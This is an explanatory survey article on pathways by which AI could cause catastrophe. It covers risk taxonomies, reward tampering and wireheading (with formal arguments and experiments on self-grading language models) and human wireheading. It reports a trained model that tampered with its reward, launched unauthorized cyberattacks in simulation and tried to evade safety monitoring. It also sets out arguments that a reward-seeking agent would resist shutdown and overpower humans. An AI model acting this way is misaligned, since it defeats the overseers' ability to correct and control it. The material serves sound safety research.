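# Pathways to AI-caused catastrophe that do not require an AI to target humanity, and how their probabilities are combined

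## Catastrophe without an AI that sets out to destroy humanity

Researchers' best-known account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a global scale is the deliberate-targeting scenario, in which an AI system intentionally kills or overpowers humanity as part of its plan. This is one of many pathways, where a pathway is any causal sequence from the development or use of AI to a catastrophe. In some of the others, people die because an AI system disregards them or breaks down. In another, people live comfortably but no longer have a say in what happens.

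*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the standard version of the deliberate scenario to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A single AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent, meaning much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, while the rest of the world looks much as it does today. It has a trivial goal, which in Bostrom's example is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make more of them by taking more matter and energy, and by stopping people who might notice and switch it off. The same steps would help with very different goals, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. In the end the system turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory.

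The AI in this story doesn't need to hate people or even be conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an unconscious AI could pose no threat. The killing is deliberate only in the sense that it is a step in the AI's plan. It remains unsettled whether a real system would form such a plan and carry it out. The same article quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from its makers') poses a large existential risk or that it poses no existential risk.

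### Catastrophe, extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different sizes. A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms or sets back civilization across the world, which is roughly the definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives an idea of the scale: several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Humanity could recover from many such events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define three endpoints from which it could not:

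- Extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible collapse: people survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep up or rebuild a viable civilization. A rebuilt civilization need not resemble the present one to count.
- Permanent disempowerment: people survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but they have permanently lost meaningful influence over how civilization develops, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

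An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Any of the three endpoints qualifies, so that

E = E(extinction) ∪ E(collapse) ∪ E(disempowerment),

where one is enough and several can happen together. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise count a permanent dystopia. The U.S. Code is stricter: there "existential risk" means the potential for human extinction and nothing else, so a tyranny that lasted for ever would not qualify. Two people who disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk may only be disagreeing about this definition.

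A pathway can disempower humanity without causing extinction or collapse. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI has no interest in people and moves its activity into space. It leaves a guardian system on Earth to stop anyone from building a rival AI or space weapons. Nobody has died and life goes on much as it does now, but humanity has lost its future beyond Earth and the power to choose a different one. Extinction or collapse could still follow, because people without advanced AI of their own would struggle to contain engineered diseases or deflect an asteroid.

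An AI could also cause mass death without causing extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reports his team's conclusion that some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

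Vermeer concludes, contrary to much of the literature on undirected pathways, that none of his team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the means to keep running after society had collapsed. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a campaigning reply from Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI which had already taken control would have billions of years to cause extinction, even with simple technology. This addresses how difficult extinction would be, but not Vermeer's claim that the AI would have to aim for it, because the reply still assumes a plan to kill. Vermeer's claim is narrower than it first appears, however, because his team studied only three means (nuclear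 war, pathogens and climate change) and one outcome, extinction. Collapse and disempowerment could occur without anyone hunting down the last survivors.

### How the harm relates to anyone's aims

The endpoint measures how bad the outcome is. For classifying how the harm came about, Turchin and Denkenberger offer a useful starting point. They adopted an existing distinction between "errors" and "terrors", and added gambles by people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, and harms that arise from the interaction of many agents. Their list concerns human will, but it extends fairly easily to AI systems.

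An agent intends harm when it causes that harm on purpose, as an end or as a means. A doomsday cult that uses AI to make a weapon intends harm, and so does an AI that kills people to stop them from building a competitor. Harm is a foreseen side effect when the agent predicts it and goes ahead anyway. Examples are a company owner who puts profit before safety and an AI that knowingly exposes the Earth to radioactive exhaust from its starships.

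An unintended error is harm that nobody sought or predicted. Computer mistakes have brought nuclear forces close to war, and in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to recognize that a warning of attack was false. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that errors can also occur without a malfunction, when a system performs its assigned task very well but produces exactly what its designers were trying to avoid.

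Finally, harm can come from many actors together rather than from any one of them. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and caused a crash that no firm had planned. It wiped about a trillion dollars off US share prices, which recovered within half an hour.

Whether a catastrophe counts as intended depends on whose aims we consider. The engineers who built the paperclip system didn't mean to end the world, while the system disables its overseers deliberately and may kill everyone else only as a side effect of using their atoms. Much of the disagreement between published taxonomies comes from this choice of viewpoint.

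### Turchin and Denkenberger's classification

Turchin and Denkenberger thought the debate had clustered around two cases, AI-driven unemployment and the paperclip maximiser, and they drew up a table to show the cases between and beyond them. One axis is the power of the AI, in eight levels. These range from narrow systems that are good at one kind of task, through "young" AI that is slightly above human level and still vulnerable, to mature AI that rules the Earth and perhaps spreads through the galaxy. The other axis is agency, meaning whose choices or mistakes cause the harm. Its ten columns include human error, human malice, bugs in the AI, an AI with the wrong goals, and interactions among many agents. Another column covers disasters that happen because no capable AI exists to prevent them.

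AI power grows with time, so an entry's level suggests how long people have to prepare. Its column suggests whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Deliberate killing for world domination occupies a single cell, in the column for an AI with the wrong goals and at the level where it turns on its makers.

The entry for human error at the lowest level of power is an accident in critical infrastructure. Power generation, transport and food production come to depend wholly on computers. Someone then releases a computer virus with enough AI to adapt to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it. The virus may be a military weapon that spreads beyond its target. When the computers fail, people lose food, heating and medicine, and dams and nuclear plants go without safety maintenance. Turchin and Denkenberger do not expect a virus that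 hits only one domain to cause extinction. They think that would take many viruses at once, or one that reached almost every computer. The scheme has a weakness here, because an escaped weapon involves both malice and error.

One level higher, where robots have some command of language and other skills, the column for interacting agents contains an "ascending non-human economy". Automated businesses trade with one another until the economy can run without people. No business or AI aims at that result. Market forces then gradually push people out.

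The third case, near the top of the scale, is a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own rule. The column for bugs includes the possibility that the singleton stops working. Each time it rewrites its own code it can introduce new faults, and its possible internal states eventually become too numerous to test. A decaying atom could then flip one bit in the description of its goal, or a restart could fail, and the singleton would halt. Everything it runs would stop too, by then perhaps including brain implants and the defences against other AIs, and the halt would be more dangerous the more advanced the singleton was.

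Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that the danger peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI, or a group of them, gains global power, and that a late halt is improbable, but they left the relative probability of these risks to future work. An entry in the table therefore means only that someone has described a mechanism, and a long list of mechanisms is not yet evidence of a large risk.

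### Sorting by accountability, or by intent and competence

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, use a decision tree to sort risks into six types by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. One type is diffusion of responsibility, where no institution is primarily to blame. The other five are technology with a bigger effect than its makers expected, technology with a worse effect than they expected, makers' indifference to the harm, weaponization by criminals and weaponization by states. The tree is meant to cover every case, but Critch and Russell concede that this alone proves little, since a scheme based on whether the day of the month is a prime number would too.

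Critch and Russell's scheme is good at bringing out harm that no single actor causes. Their story of a "Production Web" supplies the detail that the ascending economy lacks. Managers adopt software that does their own jobs. Fully automated companies undercut the others, and prefer to deal with one another because those deals close faster. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives have diverged from human welfare, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are being depleted. If that could happen, Vermeer would be wrong that extinction requires an AI with extinction as its objective. But the story is a fictional illustration, and it includes no figures for how fast these resources would run out.

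Chin describes six risks along seven dimensions, among them intent, competency and entity. Intent is whether anyone meant the harm. Competency is whether the system succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want. Entity is whether the harm comes from humans, AI or both together. Chin rates intent as "variable" even for a sudden AI takeover, because the AI need only be competent enough to carry out plans that end in catastrophe. For gradual loss of control, Chin rates competency as "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table. Like Turchin and Denkenberger, Chin assigns no probabilities.

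The same three cases land in quite different places:

| Case | Turchin and Denkenberger | Critch and Russell | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen | Narrow AI; human terror | Criminal weaponization | Intentional; competent; humans |
| A superintelligent AI takes over | Young AI; non-aligned AI | Worse than expected | Intent variable; competent; AI |
| Automated firms displace people | Narrow AI; interaction of agents | Diffusion of responsibility | Unintentional; competency and entity variable |

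### Six pathways that run into one another

The literature describes six main kinds of pathway besides deliberate targeting and human misuse. An AI system may seize control of its own reward signal. It may give people pleasure in place of the things they value. One power may come to rule permanently. AI systems may go to war with each other. Humans may gradually lose influence. People may die because an AI is indifferent to them or because an AI they depend on fails.

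These six pathways can overlap, and one can lead to another. Turchin and Denkenberger think a war between AI systems might end with one of them ruling alone. A singleton that seized control of its own reward signal might stop all outside activity, and whatever it had been running would then fail. AI-made entertainment as addictive as a drug could draw people away from work and family life, which would reduce their influence.

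Pathways can also share a cause. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a failure that spreads from one system to the next from a shared weakness that brings several down at once. Competition between developers is a shared weakness because it may lead a company or state to skimp on testing, hand over more decisions to machines and deploy weapons early. Other pathways exclude each other, as Hendrycks and colleagues note of the catastrophes they describe. For example, a singleton that forms early has no rivals to fight. The combined probability of separate pathways can be higher than that of any one of them, but how much higher depends on how the pathways are related.

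## AI systems that seize control of their own reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers choose a rule for calculating the reward that they hope will make it high when the agent does what they want, such as winning a game or writing code that works.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward process with several parts: a program that calculates the reward, sensors that feed it information, and often some way for users to correct the program. These parts all physically exist in the world where the agent acts, so an agent that can affect them can raise its reward without doing the task.

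Researchers call this wireheading, after an experiment on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the animals turn on the current by pressing a button. The rats kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep. Pleasure normally steers a rat towards food, but the electrodes supplied pleasure without food.

### Hacking the score and tampering with it

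Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers that it can do both by turning in circles. The scoring works as written, but the rule is poor. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement itself. Africa and Ting point out in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026) that the two problems need different remedies. Designers can fix a poor rule by writing a better one, but even a perfect rule doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the result.

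Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into two types. An agent may change the reward function, the rule that turns information into a number. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. Or an agent may corrupt the reward function's inputs. A self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver could use it to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

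The boundary between seizing control of the reward signal and ordinary reward hacking is blurry. A robotic gripper once learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues would count holding a picture in front of the camera as input tampering, which is fairly similar to what the gripper did. Under their definition, whether the gripper tampered with its input depends on how much variation in the camera's view the designers meant to allow.

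Everitt and colleagues use a small grid game to show how an agent can gain reward by tampering with its reward function. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designers want only diamonds. The reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, but a user corrects it if the agent walks past. The grid also has tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The agent gets the most reward by setting both values to +1 and then pushing rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

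### When tampering beats doing the task

Africa and Ting prove a lemma that gives conditions under which tampering is always the better choice. It uses a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the lemma rests on three assumptions:

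- The tampering action yields the full reward of 1 on average.
- Every honest action yields at most r on average, where r is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every situation.

An agent that tampers at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

The reward at each step is at most 1, so no plan can receive a total discounted reward above 1/(1−γ). If the agent takes one honest action and then acts optimally, it receives at most r immediately and at most 1/(1−γ) from the next step onward, discounted by γ. Its total is therefore at most r + γ/(1−γ).

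Since 1/(1−γ) equals 1 + γ/(1−γ), constant tampering is worth at least 1 − r more than starting with an honest action, and 1 − r is greater than zero. For example, with r = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, constant tampering is worth 10, while starting with a single honest action is worth at most 9.9. The result holds however patient the agent is.

The result depends mostly on the assumptions that tampering loses no reward, never stops working, and is never punished. Deducting reward for tampering breaks the first assumption, and an overseer who removes the opportunity breaks the third. The lemma also applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

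### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting then tested whether models learn to tamper with their reward during training. Developers increasingly use language models to assess their own output, and a model whose grade for itself determines its reward can tamper just by writing down a high grade. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (about 8 and 7 billion parameters), on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap.

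The training had three versions. In the control version, the reward was an external score. In the "honest" version, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the "selfgrade" version, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward.

On summarization, the reward in the selfgrade version rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. The control version reached about 0.20 on both. The average gap between grade and accuracy was 0.92 in the selfgrade version and 0.55 in the honest version, where inflating the grade did not raise the reward. So more than half of the selfgrade gap was ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added roughly 0.37. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the selfgrade gap was much smaller, at about 0.20. Mistral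 still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

The experiment confirms that ordinary training teaches a model to tamper with its reward signal when there is an obvious way to do so without penalty. It is weaker evidence about systems that would have to search for a way to tamper.

### Tampering when the task pays more

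In the lemma, tampering is the best available plan. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built a case in which abandoning the task was a bad plan, but the agents still failed at the task.

The agents played DoorKey, a grid game in which the player picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Reaching the goal paid a reward. Each agent also had three artificial "needs", which were to see new views, grasp objects and open doors. The needs grew with time, and relieving them paid a reward too. Metoyer measures the total need by D, the sum of the squares of the three needs. Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. The extra reward at each step is the fall in D. In a game of ten steps, say, the intermediate values cancel:

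(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₉ − D₁₀) = D₀ − D₁₀ ≤ 0.75.

An agent cannot earn more than 0.75 this way, however often it relieves its needs. Some researchers have proposed such bounded rewards as a safer target because the agent has less to gain from extreme behaviour.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned to solve DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, KeyCorridor, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none. The trained agents earned about 0.7, and an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. But on each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal.

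This looks more like a failure to learn than a successful plan to tamper. The agents' choices stayed close to random, and when the needs grew slowly they pressed the reset less often than a random player would. Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A random player presses the reset about once every seven steps, which probably collects most of the available relief, and these frequent small rewards may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

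A small penalty for each press solved the problem. In one DoorKey set-up with the reset, 1 run in 20 succeeded with no penalty, 3 in 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1, although Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1. The study covers one learning algorithm and two games, and a different setting for how much the agents explore might change the result. Still, it is a reason not to rely on an analysis of incentives alone, because the agents that failed never learned the task even though the reward gave them no reason to give it up.

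### Reward tampering in frontier models

The strongest evidence from a large model comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). The paper describes how Anthropic trained a model the size of its Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests the model, called Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

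The researchers conclude that the model seeks reward "on the episode", meaning within the task at hand. They found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or attempts to gain reward beyond the episode. The experiment used production environments with real flaws, but the researchers chose those environments because they were hackable. The results therefore show what careless training could produce, but not how often it happens.

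A related concern is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts misbehaving in other ways. Anthropic reported this in 2025 for reward hacking in production training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect outside a company's production systems.

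Reassuring test results deserve some caution. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as it went on to find.

### From a seized signal to a catastrophe

An agent that fully controls its reward might do nothing else. The self-driving car with the faulty GPS receiver, for example, stops. An inert system is mainly a nuisance, unless people depend on it for something vital.

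Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it could deceive itself. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward, before they arrive. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that it has such a box, and that honest work earns r̄ on average. Trying the box is worth at least p, because the box pays the full reward of 1 if it exists. Ignoring the box is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), since honest work could pay up to 1 if there is no box. Trying it is therefore better once

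p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent should use the box as soon as it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

This invites comparison with drug addiction, but Ring and Orseau note an important difference. A drug user's thinking suffers, whereas the agent can fix its reward at 1 and still reason and receive information about the world. It can therefore still notice threats. (An agent that aims to predict its own observations is closer to the addict, because it has to replace what it sees with something predictable.)

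Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to alter the agent's code. The agent now receives full reward for exactly as long as its original program keeps running, so the best policy for a reward-maximizing agent is the same as the best policy for an agent whose only aim is to survive. They argue this for a simplified case with two possible programs and present their results as arguments rather than theorems.

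An AI might be able to survive by hiding or negotiating, without conquest. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to expect worse. Cohen and Hutter explain it with an example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward.

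All the agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses: its reward equals the number on the box, or its reward equals the number the camera records. The agent can find out which is right by putting a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by making sure the camera records a 1, whatever is happening in the world.

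An agent that controls its own reward signal also does best by making sure it never loses that control. Asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans" might damage the camera that reads its reward, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would be competing with a very advanced agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

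### How much protection is worth

A simple calculation shows how much this conclusion depends on patience. Suppose an agent has seized its reward and earns 1 per step. At every step there is a chance h that it loses the channel for good, perhaps because a part breaks or someone switches it off. Let V be the value of its position. The agent earns 1 now, and with probability 1 − h it is in the same position one step later, so

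V = 1 + γ(1−h)V, which gives V = 1/(1−γ(1−h)).

| Discount factor | h = 0.001 | h = 0.0001 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
| γ = 0.9 | 9.91 | 9.99 | 10 |

Cutting the danger from 0.001 to 0.0001 nearly doubles the value for the patient agent but adds less than 1 percent for the impatient one.

The same figures show when a fight would be worthwhile. Suppose the agent can try to remove every threat at once but loses all future reward if it fails. When h is 0.001, the patient agent gives up an expected reward of 500 for a chance at 1,000, so it gains on average if the attempt is more than 50 percent likely to succeed. The impatient agent would need a chance of about 99 percent, and a patient agent that had already reduced h to 0.0001 would need about 91 percent.

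Cohen and Hutter are therefore right that more protection always has some value. But the last reductions in risk add little, so an agent would gain from seeking them only if the attempt took few resources and was very likely to work. An agent that people might switch off at any moment has much more to gain from fighting them than one whose reward is already secure.

Hacker-Opus resembles the impatient agent. An agent that values only reward within the current task has no reason to build defenses to protect the signal afterwards. A short horizon limits the scale of the harm but does not prevent it, since Hacker-Opus carried out its cyberattacks for the sake of the current task.

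### Whether the assumptions hold

Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, discusses the six assumptions on which the case rests:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is just the physical signal.
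4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The sixth assumption is almost true by definition, because Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" for an AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. He expects human-level AI to pose this danger only by helping to build something stronger. The third and fourth assumptions are easier to doubt. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably assume that reward comes from winning at chess. For an agent with a short horizon, even a brief experiment would use up much of the time in which it could earn reward. Cohen accepts both points, but expects many developers to want agents that work in the real world and plan far ahead.

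Cohen gives a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without special precautions would break at least one of the argument's assumptions, and he regards this as optimistic. After adding other ways of surviving, such as well-enforced laws, he puts the chance of catastrophe at 39 percent or more if human-level AI arrives by 2070. These percentages are his own judgement and do not follow from the argument. A reader who thought almost all advanced agents would have short horizons could reach a far lower figure.

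A deeper objection is that trained systems may not value reward at all. Training uses reward to adjust a network towards behaviour that scores well. A network trained on chess may try to win without any notion of reward. Critics add that human brains also learn by reinforcement, yet most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own dopamine.

Cohen replies that people are a poor model of a system shaped by reward alone, because they also have innate drives. He describes a task in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to work out what produces the score in each game and then pursue that. He argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would try it elsewhere too.

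A commenter on Cohen's essay replies that an agent could pursue a high score because it is competitive or likes video games, without caring about reward for its own sake. This matters for the argument about protection, because an agent that wants a score only as a means to something else has no reason to protect its reward signal indefinitely. But the commenter also thinks that an agent with almost any goal would benefit from controlling its own training, which could otherwise change that goal. Such an agent might seize its reward channel even if it didn't value reward.

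Researchers have begun to test whether models seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training models to believe that automated graders prefer double quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, then checking which preference the models followed. The test works only if the models believe what they have learned. In about 26,000 samples from a model trained to hack rewards, automated screening and human review found only one in which the model raised the possibility that the information was false. Together with Hacker-Opus, this work lets researchers measure reward-seeking in a given model rather than assume that all trained systems have it or that none do.

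### Designs that remove the incentive

Everitt and colleagues don't expect locks or encryption to hold against an agent of unlimited ability, so they look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. In one such design, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, even if that function might later change. Rewriting the function then has no benefit, because the current function doesn't count the extra reward that the new one would give.

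In the game with rocks and diamonds, an agent that takes future changes in its own behaviour into account when it plans will avoid the user to protect its mistaken reward function, and will keep collecting rocks. An agent that ignores those changes when it plans will accept the correction and collect diamonds.

This does not address false inputs, so Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that designers define the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. The agent then gains nothing by feeding its camera a false image, because its model still represents the world as unchanged. Hibbard grants that the model has to be accurate, but thinks that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking one object for another.

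Cohen considers this unworkable outside a known environment. Nobody can write an accurate model of the whole world by hand, and an agent that learns its own model has to consider the hypothesis that its goal is just the physical signal. Everitt and colleagues themselves left turning their principles into practical algorithms for future work.

### Where this becomes deliberate targeting

An agent protecting its reward signal falls under the deliberate-targeting scenario once it acts against people because they might interfere. If it disarms or kills people so that they can't switch it off, it intends the harm as a means to its goal. Bostrom's paperclip maker does the same when it stops people from shutting it down, except that its final goal is to make paperclips rather than to secure reward.

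Extinction through competition for energy belongs with deliberate targeting, though this is less obvious. The agent might have no aims concerning people and kill them only as a side effect. But people would resist, and Cohen holds that an agent could withstand them only by taking over strategically important infrastructure, which means overpowering humanity on purpose. Anyone who also lists this route as a separate wireheading pathway will count the same deaths twice. An inert system that people rely on can fail, and an agent can do damage while chasing reward within a single task, without any such takeover.

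## AI systems that give people pleasure in place of what they value

An AI system that is rewarded for people's reactions can increase its reward by changing the people themselves. This is called wireheading of humans, and the system does it by producing pleasure, or some outward sign of it, through electrodes, drugs, or an environment tuned to hold attention.

This pathway begins when developers want something hard to measure, such as happiness, so they choose a measurable sign of it, such as smiles, approving ratings or minutes of use. The system finds ways to increase that sign without providing what the developers wanted. People's habits and tastes then adapt to what the system gives them. Eventually they don't want to go back, and because they judge their lives by their new tastes, no one can tell from their ratings that anything has gone wrong.

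### Smiles and electrodes

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of a far more intelligent machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than any human and would never mistake a tiny picture for a real smile.

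Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) answers by counting the possible concepts of "smile". A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A concept of "smile" classifies every picture as a smile or not, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible concepts. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts. After thousands of pictures, a vast number of concepts still fit every example but classify the microscopic smiley face differently. Which of these the machine adopts depends on how it learns.

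Hibbard was partly right. Today's AI models easily distinguish a smiling person from a drawing of one, so their way of learning evidently suits many human concepts. But Yudkowsky has another objection, which applies even if the machine's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile and start making copies.

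Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers did not foresee and would not want. John Danaher describes Bostrom's examples in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In one, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If the programmers forbid it to touch those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. In another, an AI whose goal is to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres.

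Bostrom accepts that such an intelligent machine would know what its programmers meant, but its goal would still be the one they wrote. It might use that knowledge only to appear obedient until nobody could stop it. Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think this argument assumes a style of AI that developers need not adopt. Language models fit the assumption less well than Bostrom's imagined system, because developers train them to follow instructions in their ordinary sense. But developers who also train a model on users' approval are again rewarding a sign of satisfaction.

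An AI would have to overpower humanity before it could force electrodes on everyone, so that version belongs with the scenario in which AI deliberately targets humanity. People could also accept the pleasure willingly, which would require a much less capable AI. Turchin and Denkenberger place the smile maximizer at the level of an AI that already rules the Earth, but think narrow AI could produce a "superaddictive" drug. In their scenario, people lose their jobs to automation and live on a basic income. Feeling useless, they turn to designer drugs, games, virtual reality and robotic partners, and life expectancy and fertility fall. Turchin and Denkenberger see an early form of this in Japan's hikikomori, people who withdraw from society, though hikikomori existed before AI-made entertainment.

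### Whether a pleasant life could be a catastrophe

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. To a hedonist, a world of people in lasting bliss looks more like a success than a catastrophe. David Pearce argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that people already spend much of their time trying to be happy and often fail, so engineering happiness would give them what they wanted. Bostrom has also become more open to the idea. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, he urges readers not to dismiss safe wireheading reflexively.

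This reply applies only when people really feel pleasure. Someone whose face is paralysed into a smile may be miserable, and a molecular smiley face feels nothing, so a hedonist would also regard a universe full of either as a disaster.

The best-known argument against hedonism is the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* sets out his later version, in which users plug in for life and forget that they did. Everyone can plug in, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. If only experience matters, everyone should plug in. Most people refuse, which many philosophers took as strong evidence that contact with reality is valuable in itself.

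Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 percent) chose reality over the machine. Felipe De Brigard had earlier reversed the question, asking participants to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along. In one version, only 3 of 24 chose to leave, but that figure exaggerates the effect because leaving meant life as a prisoner. In versions that described a neutral real life and emphasized the upheaval of leaving, 59 percent of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine, as did 71 percent of a broader sample that Basil Smith questioned.

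De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, may explain much of the reluctance to plug in. Smith suggests more charitably that people may sensibly want to keep the relationships they have, an explanation Weijers set out to investigate in *Experience machine experiments*. To reduce the influence of the status quo, Weijers also asked students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. This time 55 percent chose the machine. He concluded that the result neither refutes nor supports the view that only experience matters.

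Whether or not attachment to the status quo is rational, it makes people unlikely to abandon their lives for a machine all at once. It protects them much less against a gradual change, and would discourage them from going back afterwards. People also accept a less drastic substitute more readily. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gave pleasure without altering what people perceived, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent. Drugs and entertainment are more like the pill than the machine.

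The thought experiment also leaves out what people owe to others, although some of those who refused to enter the machine gave that as their reason. Even someone who wanted only to maximize total happiness would have reason to stay outside while they could help others. A civilization could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe even if everyone inside the machine had a good life, because future generations might never exist and nobody would be working toward anything else humanity could have achieved.

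### Models that learn to please

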